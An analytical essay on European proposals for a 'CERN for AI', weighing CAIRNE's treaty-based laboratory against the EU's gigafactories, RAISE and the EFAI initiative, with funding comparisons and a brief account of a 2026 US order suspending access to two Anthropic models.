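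The main counterexample is Mistral, a French company that develops language models. Kaufmann (2026) reported in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* that it raised about 1.7 billion euros in September 2025, at a valuation of nearly 12 billion. In January 2024, Hoos had doubted that Mistral or Germany's Aleph Alpha would ever have the resources to compete with the American giants. Mistral has grown a great deal since then, but its valuation is less than the moonshot's proposed spending for one year.

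A European model would still leave Europe dependent on American chips. In October 2026 the German government announced a partnership with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* (Glauner, Ommer and colleagues, 2026), Björn Ommer of LMU Munich considered the partnership necessary for now, because countries that refuse the best available chips also lose the chance to develop their own AI. He wanted Europe to control how it used the hardware while building up alternatives. A CERN for AI would face the same problem from the start. The dependence is partly mutual, since the Dutch company ASML is the largest supplier of the advanced machines that print circuits onto chips.

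### The dependence is harmful

CLAIRE originally argued that dependence would damage the economy, speed up the loss of researchers, and leave Europeans using opaque systems that did not fit their values. In 2023 CLAIRE and euRobotics added that this mismatch mattered most in healthcare, education and law enforcement.

Naudé replied with the theory of comparative advantage, which holds that countries do better by specialising in what they are relatively good at and trading for the rest. Europeans drink excellent coffee without growing it, he wrote, and they could import AI in the same way. If they worry that imported AI is untrustworthy, they can set strict standards for it, as they do for food and medicines.

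The order that the US government issued to Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, on 12 June 2026 is a better argument for sovereignty than any in CLAIRE's documents. It required the company to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

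Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. It said that in the demonstration it had seen, the method found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

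The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to Miller (2026), *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The European AI Forum, an association of more than 3,000 AI companies and researchers, responded within two days. In *No surprise, no wake-up call — this is the reckoning* (2026), it warned that Washington could at any moment switch off systems used by hospitals, banks and courts. It called for governments to triple public investment in European models and to favour European suppliers. The forum's members, like CLAIRE's, would profit from what they were asking for. The forum wanted the money to go to existing projects, such as OpenEuroLLM and SOOFI, and did not call for a central laboratory.

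The episode weakens the coffee analogy, because many countries grow coffee and none of them can disable beans already delivered to Europe. Import standards also don't help when the exporter's government forbids the export. But the restriction lasted less than three weeks and affected two models, so a hospital with a second supplier could have kept working. It could also have run an openly released model on its own computers, where the US government could not withdraw it. Bernhard Rohleder of the German industry association Bitkom told Kaufmann that a country is digitally sovereign if it has substantial capabilities in key technologies and can choose where it buys the rest. By that standard, Europe needs some strong AI of its own but doesn't need to replace every American system.

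Naudé also doubted that generative AI was important enough to justify the expense. He quoted Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs, who had said that 18 months after its introduction nobody had found a truly transformative use for it. That view now looks wrong, because by June 2026 Anthropic was describing a model with hundreds of millions of users, and the US government considered access to it a matter of national security. Naudé also cited the economist Daron Acemoglu, who had forecast that AI would add at most 0.9 per cent to American GDP over a decade. It is too early to check that forecast.

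He found it inconsistent for Europe's AI community to spend years warning of AI's harms and then ask for billions to build it. This objection fails because governments both regulate medicines and fund medical research. CLAIRE wanted the public money for systems that would meet the EU's requirements. Naudé made a stronger point when he warned that national or continental moonshots provoke rivals to start their own. CLAIRE and euRobotics partly anticipated this by inviting Canada, Japan and "possibly the United States" to join, although American membership would be odd in a plan for independence from America.

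### No single state can match the scale

In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens base this premise on CERN's history. After the Second World War, many of Europe's best physicists were leaving for the United States, and no European country could rival the superpowers alone. CERN's founding states therefore pooled their money. Hoos and Irgens argue that Europe now faces a similar loss of talent and control in AI.

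Whether any state could manage alone depends on the price. Germany or France could afford Hoos's "small billions" for one public model. A public institute in Japan has trained a language model on Japanese text, and Britain considered a national "BritGPT" before its prime minister backed away. Hardly any European government would pay 16.7 billion euros a year by itself. Germany's partnership with Nvidia reportedly involved hundreds of millions, which Patrick Glauner of the Deggendorf Institute of Technology considered far too little.

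Even if countries split the cost, they may not agree to pay it. CERN wants to build a new collider for about 17 billion euros, and Germany has called it unaffordable. Naudé asked what hope there was for 100 billion if CERN's own members balked at 17 billion. CLAIRE and euRobotics justify the larger sum by arguing that AI affects every part of the economy, which is not true of a particle collider. That may justify spending more, but ministers would still have to find the money. A smaller group of countries might agree more easily. In June 2026 DFKI and Inria, France's public institute for computer science, were about to sign an agreement for a joint centre with offices in Germany and France.

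### Companies and existing EU programmes will not supply it

CLAIRE opposed leaving AI to companies partly because it wanted the public to own the results. It compared AI to the sequencing of the human genome, which it considered too important to leave to industry alone. Hoos also thought a public project would be safer because investors would not be rushing it. He criticised the big technology companies for adding restraints "as band aids" to systems that nobody really understood. However, his plan to release the model as open source creates a safety problem, since other people could remove its safeguards.

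He was also unhappy with the Commission. He said officials liked the idea of a public model but thought one, two or three Horizon Europe projects could produce it. Such projects typically get tens of millions of euros. A Commission spokesperson pointed to plans for 1 billion euros a year across two EU programmes, about 6 per cent of the moonshot's annual cost. The Commission has since announced larger schemes, but Hoos and Irgens argue these also fall short. Others say the schemes lack focus. In the Centre for Future Generations' *The RAISE trilemma*, Max Reddel said the Commission's strategy for AI in science was "trying to do too many things at once".

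Many people who share CLAIRE's worry about dependence would rather help companies. Glauner argued that computing power was not Europe's main problem. He wanted more venture capital, lighter regulation and cheaper energy, and thought Europe should concentrate on efficient models and industrial uses instead of ever larger language models. The *Abschlussbericht* of a German commission on competition and AI (Kommission Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz) similarly rejects state protection as a substitute for entrepreneurial courage.

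CLAIRE and euRobotics cited Airbus as proof that Europe can catch up with American industry. Naudé answered that subsidies like those for Airbus would break World Trade Organization rules and might start a trade war. A public laboratory that gave away its results would be less open to this objection than a subsidised company, but Airbus would then be a poor comparison.

Speed is a bigger problem. Particle physicists can wait decades for a machine because no company will sell them a better one in the meantime, but AI companies release new models every few months. Konrad Seifert, in *All sounds good except when you look*, counts almost four and a half years from the first proposal for CERN in December 1949 to the ratification of its treaty. At that pace, if governments had started when CLAIRE published the moonshot, they would have ratified a treaty in spring 2028, with less than two years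 left to meet the goal. If they started now, they would ratify one in mid-2031.

A centre designed around the weaknesses of AI in 2024 would already need a new plan. In January of that year, Hoos thought language models made too many errors for "all but the most trivial programming exercises", and he doubted that more data and computing power would improve them much. Less than two and a half years later, the US government was restricting models known for their skill at finding flaws in software.

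Hoos suggested at the time that the project could be a "joint undertaking", a body the EU can create under its own law without a new treaty. But in 2026 he and Irgens argued for a treaty, because it would give the centre independence and stable funding. A treaty makes sense for an institution meant to last for decades, and a laboratory working on methods that companies neglect would not have to match every product release. It makes much less sense for the moonshot, which had to deliver working alternatives by a fixed date.

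### A central public site would do better than scattered grants

According to Rüland in *How to lobby for large international science projects*, CAIRNE's founders wanted a central site for two main reasons. They thought that bringing the best researchers together would help a fragmented field agree on a few priorities, and that Europe needed more hardware. In 2020, the Commission similarly warned that no European research centre had the scale to compete with the world's leading institutes, Times Higher Education reported.

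Critics whom Rüland interviewed answered that computing for AI does not have to be in one place, because AI researchers can use a distant computer over the internet, whereas physicists need CERN's collider. They are right that researchers can work remotely, but training a very large model is easier when thousands of chips sit close together and exchange data quickly. Europe could still build one large computing centre without moving any scientists to it.

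The better argument for a shared site is therefore that people could work on the project full time. Hoos compared the work to a start-up, which nobody can run successfully on the side. A typical Horizon project spreads its money over many institutions whose researchers also have other duties, which suits a set of separate studies better than building one complicated system. The EU's science advisers nevertheless proposed a distributed institute for AI in science, although Hoos had objected that "any moonshot effort needs a visible focal point". The advisers said they had found no consensus among scientists on the question, according to Science|Business' *How Europe can show leadership for AI in science*.

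Past European projects offer mixed evidence. CERN, Airbus and the European Space Agency succeeded, but Quaero, a Franco-German attempt in the 2000s to rival Google's search engine, did not, and Gaia-X, a plan for European data infrastructure, suffered long delays. Hoos said such experiences had made the Commission reluctant to invest on a large scale. But Quaero and Gaia-X were both consortia of many organisations, so they are at least as much a warning against dispersed management as against ambition.

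A central site could not match American salaries, though Hoos hoped that enough researchers would care about more than money, as he believed his own students did. Governments, roboticists and small companies would also all want the site to serve their needs, and an AI model that has to satisfy everyone may never be finished. Starting smaller is one way to limit both problems. In *The manifesto of scholars and experts*, Tremolada described a proposal from a meeting in Bologna for a compact, independent public research centre built mainly around people. Such a centre would cost far less than the moonshot and could test whether working in one place helps European researchers, but it probably could not train models to rival the largest American ones.

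## What would count as a CERN for AI, and whether Europe has one

In early 2026 Hoos and Irgens listed six attributes that CAIRNE thinks made CERN successful:

1. States founded it by treaty, which gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
2. It is independent of industry, of any single state and of bodies such as the Commission, and it takes only public money.
3. Each member state sends one scientific and one political delegate to its governing body.
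4. Its funding is large, stable and long-term, because the treaty binds the members.
5. Its people, money and equipment are in one place.
6. Researchers come from all over Europe for limited periods and take what they have learned back home.

Hoos and Irgens credit this model with turning a modest laboratory into the world's leading centre for particle physics. But they drew all six attributes from one institution. CERN also has a collider available nowhere else, so its success alone cannot show how much the treaty or the delegates contributed.

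CLAIRE's earlier proposals had only some of these attributes. Both the Hub of 2018 and the moonshot of 2023 included a central site and temporary stays. The Hub was to have at least ten years of funding, while the moonshot was to have a much larger budget but run for only six years. The treaty and the paired delegates appear to be new. In January 2024, Hoos was still suggesting a joint undertaking instead of a treaty organisation.

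CAIRNE has changed its position on private money. In 2018 the founders wanted industry to pay part of the cost, so the Hub they first described would fail the 2026 test. The moonshot would pass on this point, because governments were to pay for all of it.

The Commission's own schemes plainly don't meet the requirements that CAIRNE has added since 2018. That doesn't make the requirements wrong, but Hoos and Irgens drew up the list while arguing that the Commission had misused the phrase "CERN for AI".

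### How the phrase entered official language

In July 2024, while seeking a second term as Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen promised to propose a European AI Research Council, in which Europe would pool its resources as it had at CERN. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank with a rival plan, quoted the pledge in its report *CERN for AI*. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki wrote that members of her new team had the job of putting the idea into practice that autumn, but that it still lacked detailed recommendations.

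In February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris, von der Leyen took credit for the idea of a "CERN of AI", which CLAIRE had been campaigning for since 2018. In the same speech she described the planned AI gigafactories, very large computing sites, as a public-private partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". They were part of InvestAI, a plan to mobilise 200 billion euros of investment in AI. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Commission launches new InvestAI initiative* quotes her promise that all scientists and companies, "not just the biggest", would be able to use the gigafactories to develop very large models.

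Hoos and Irgens accused the Commission of "playing with words". They argued that it had changed the meaning of a popular idea to suit other plans, namely the gigafactories and research calls under the heading of AI for science.

An AI gigafactory resembles CERN in that both let outside scientists share a machine that none of their own institutions could afford, and shared computing was a large part of the Hub that CLAIRE proposed in 2018. But CERN also has a common research programme and a council of member states that controls it, while a gigafactory sells or grants computing time to users who each have their own plans.

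### The gigafactories, RAISE and EFAI

The Commission opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026. Each would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, about four times the computing power of the largest data centre now running in the EU (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, 2026). Under the plan, the EU and its member states would provide about 10 billion euros and private investors 20 billion, but only about 1 billion had been committed when bidding opened. American companies will still supply the chips. The Commission wants the sites running by mid-2028 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026).

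RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is much smaller. The European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* calls it a "virtual European institute" that will coordinate computing power, data, talent and research funding. It is a distributed network with 107 million euros from Horizon Europe (CADE, *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*), which is less than the moonshot would have spent in three days.

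In October 2026 the Commission also began collecting contributions to RAISE, such as software licences, computing time and access to models, from companies and foundations. The first contributors included Nvidia, Google DeepMind, Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Contributors must promise sustained support that goes beyond their direct commercial interests. Even so, free access to American chips and models could deepen the dependence that CAIRNE wants to reduce.

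The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is the first of the three that is meant to be a laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to the French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), it will combine public computing capacity with private investment. Four of the seven states (Finland, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands) had sent CLAIRE letters of support in 2018 and 2019.

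EFAI will be a non-profit, and private partners have pledged 800 million euros over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than 1 billion euros and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. It is unclear where the laboratory will be, what exact legal form it will take, and how the states, the Commission and the private partners will share control. Its advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

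The figure for computing time is less certain. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) gives it as 100 million GPU hours a year (GPUs are the chips most used for AI), but AI agents write the site's articles and no person checks them before publication. If the figure is right, EFAI will have the equivalent of about 11,400 GPUs running continuously, roughly a ninth of the minimum for one gigafactory.

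EFAI is probably a continuation of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. The two have the same initials and non-profit form, and some of the same backers. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that the earlier project had the support of 30 leading researchers and was due to launch in late March. If they are the same project, it launched about eight months late.

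Their research plans also overlap. The earlier project's priorities included AI agents, robotics and "world models", which predict how an environment will change, according to MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. Le Fil IA gives models of the physical world as an example of what EFAI will study. Both plans suggest that EFAI will look for new methods instead of building a larger version of the systems American companies already sell.

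The private pledges come to 160 million euros a year, about 1 per cent of the 16.7 billion a year that CLAIRE and euRobotics asked for in 2023. If the full 1 billion is also spread over five years, the share rises to 1.2 per cent. These amounts may leave out much of the public computing time. At an assumed price of two euros an hour, 100 million GPU hours would add 200 million euros a year, and EFAI would still have less than 3 per cent of the moonshot's budget. EFAI is closer in size to the Hub of 2018, which would have cost about 1 billion euros a year.

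| CERN's attribute | AI gigafactories | RAISE | EFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding treaty | No, the Commission invited bids | No, it is a Commission scheme | None announced |
| Independent, with public money only | No, investors are to provide two-thirds | No, companies contribute | No, most of the reported money is private |
| Scientific and political delegates from each member | No | No | Unclear |
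| Large, stable, long-term funding | Large, but mostly not yet committed | No | Five years of private pledges |
| One physical site | No, up to seven | No, it is a network | Unclear |
| Researchers who return home | No, the sites provide computing | No, they stay at their own institutions | Unclear |

By CAIRNE's standard, Europe does not yet have a CERN for AI. EFAI comes closest because a group of states founded it to do research, but it already falls short of the public funding criterion and has no founding treaty. Hoos and Irgens called for "a coalition of EU member states and like-minded countries" to create the centre. EFAI partly fits this, although the Commission is a partner in it. They wrote months before EFAI launched, so the assessment of EFAI in the table applies their list and is not CAIRNE's own verdict.

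### Other plans under the same name

Some proposals for a CERN for AI are quite different from CAIRNE's. The Centre for Future Generations wants a body that develops the most advanced AI and makes it reliable. In its report *CERN for AI*, it calls the safety of such systems an unsolved scientific problem and argues that the EU cannot leave it to foreign companies or rely on regulation alone. It also wants the body to make Europe less dependent on others and help counter threats such as cyberattacks.

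In its later blueprint, the Centre for Future Generations proposed giving ultimate control to the member countries, which would at first be EU and European Economic Area states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. One independent expert board would check that the new body kept to its mission, and another would oversee how it scaled up and released its systems. The think tank wanted to set the body up as a joint undertaking, which Article 187 of the EU's existing treaty already allows. This would be quicker to set up than a new treaty organisation but would tie the new body to the EU institutions, and CAIRNE wants it to be independent of them.

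In 2024 the Commission's scientific advisers proposed a distributed institute with a narrower purpose, which was to help researchers in every field use AI by giving them computing power, data and expert support. RAISE is much closer to this plan than to CAIRNE's. Reddel and Pataki complained that earlier proposals for a CERN for AI had focused narrowly on using AI in science. That criticism applies to the advisers' institute but not to CLAIRE, which had wanted to advance AI itself since 2018.

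Other proposals are for an international safety laboratory. Lewis Ho and colleagues described one, the "AI Safety Project", in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). It would recruit leading researchers from around the world and give them large amounts of computing power and access to companies' most advanced models. Its only task would be to find technical ways to reduce the risks of AI. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they could do the most good.

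| Plan | Purpose | Members | Structure | Is safety research the main task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIRNE | Advance AI and make Europe less dependent | EU states and like-minded countries | Treaty organisation with one site and public money | No, though its systems should be trustworthy |
| Centre for Future Generations | Develop advanced AI that is reliable | European states and trusted partners | Joint undertaking with private partners | It is one of the main tasks |
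| Scientific advisers | Help scientists use AI | EU research institutions | Distributed institute | No |
| Ho and colleagues | Reduce the risks of advanced AI | International | Laboratory with access to companies' models | Yes |

These purposes can conflict. A safety laboratory needs the cooperation of the American companies that build the leading models, while a centre for technological sovereignty would compete with them. A safety laboratory might also keep dangerous findings secret, whereas Hoos wanted to release Europe's model as open source. CAIRNE's centre could employ safety researchers, but the six attributes do not require it to.

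EFAI's position on safety is not settled either. *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026), a July entry by an OECD analyst, describes the earlier European project as building safety tests into the development of advanced models. But it presents that project mainly as a way to coordinate existing research, which is hard to reconcile with plans for a new laboratory, so the entry is weak evidence about what EFAI will do.

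### Whether a copy of CERN would work better

The main case for EFAI's part-private form comes from the Centre for Future Generations. In *Frontier AI initiative*, written before the planned launch in early 2026, the think tank argued that a non-profit backed by both governments and private partners could take on risky research that commercial laboratories avoid, and would be under less pressure to release products quickly. It also wanted the body to move away from consensus decision-making, which it blamed for the troubles of earlier European ventures.

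CAIRNE worries that private funders would influence what the laboratory studies. The risk depends on who the funders are and what they get in return. A foundation that gives money without conditions is less of a threat than a company that expects first use of the results. CERN no longer relies only on governments to fund its plans. In December 2025 it announced that private donors had pledged 860 million euros towards its proposed new collider, slightly more than private partners have pledged to EFAI. But CERN's member states still control it and pay for its regular budget, so it could carry on if the donors withdrew, while EFAI might not survive the loss of its private partners.

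Ownership of the results also matters. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the earlier initiative planned to hand over promising ventures once "private capital can take over". Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* described the seven states' launch as a collaboration to foster start-ups. Start-ups could get new methods into use faster than a public laboratory would. However, CLAIRE wanted the public to own what it had paid for, and a successful start-up can be sold to an American buyer.

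A single site is probably the easiest of the six attributes to give up. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory, on which ELLIS modelled itself, is an intergovernmental organisation with a founding treaty and several sites, and most of its scientists return to other institutions after a limited number of years. A European AI centre could do the same, provided each site had a team large enough to build something together.

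The Centre for Future Generations thinks the current schemes could also complement one another. The gigafactories would supply computing power, RAISE would coordinate existing researchers, and the new laboratory would do work that needs a dedicated team or tight security. This would cover much of what CLAIRE wanted from the Hub. But three separate management teams would have to agree on priorities, whereas at CERN one council controls the budget, the laboratory and the collider. A team at EFAI might also have to compete with paying customers for time at a gigafactory.

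If the aim were to match the largest American models, a treaty or a better structure would not make up for too little money. The Centre for Future Generations cited estimates that the cost of developing such models multiplies by 3.5 each year, and that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train them. EFAI has about a billion dollars for five years. It could still pay for a serious search for new methods, but it would need far more money, or a rich partner, to turn a discovery into a system that competes with the leading ones.
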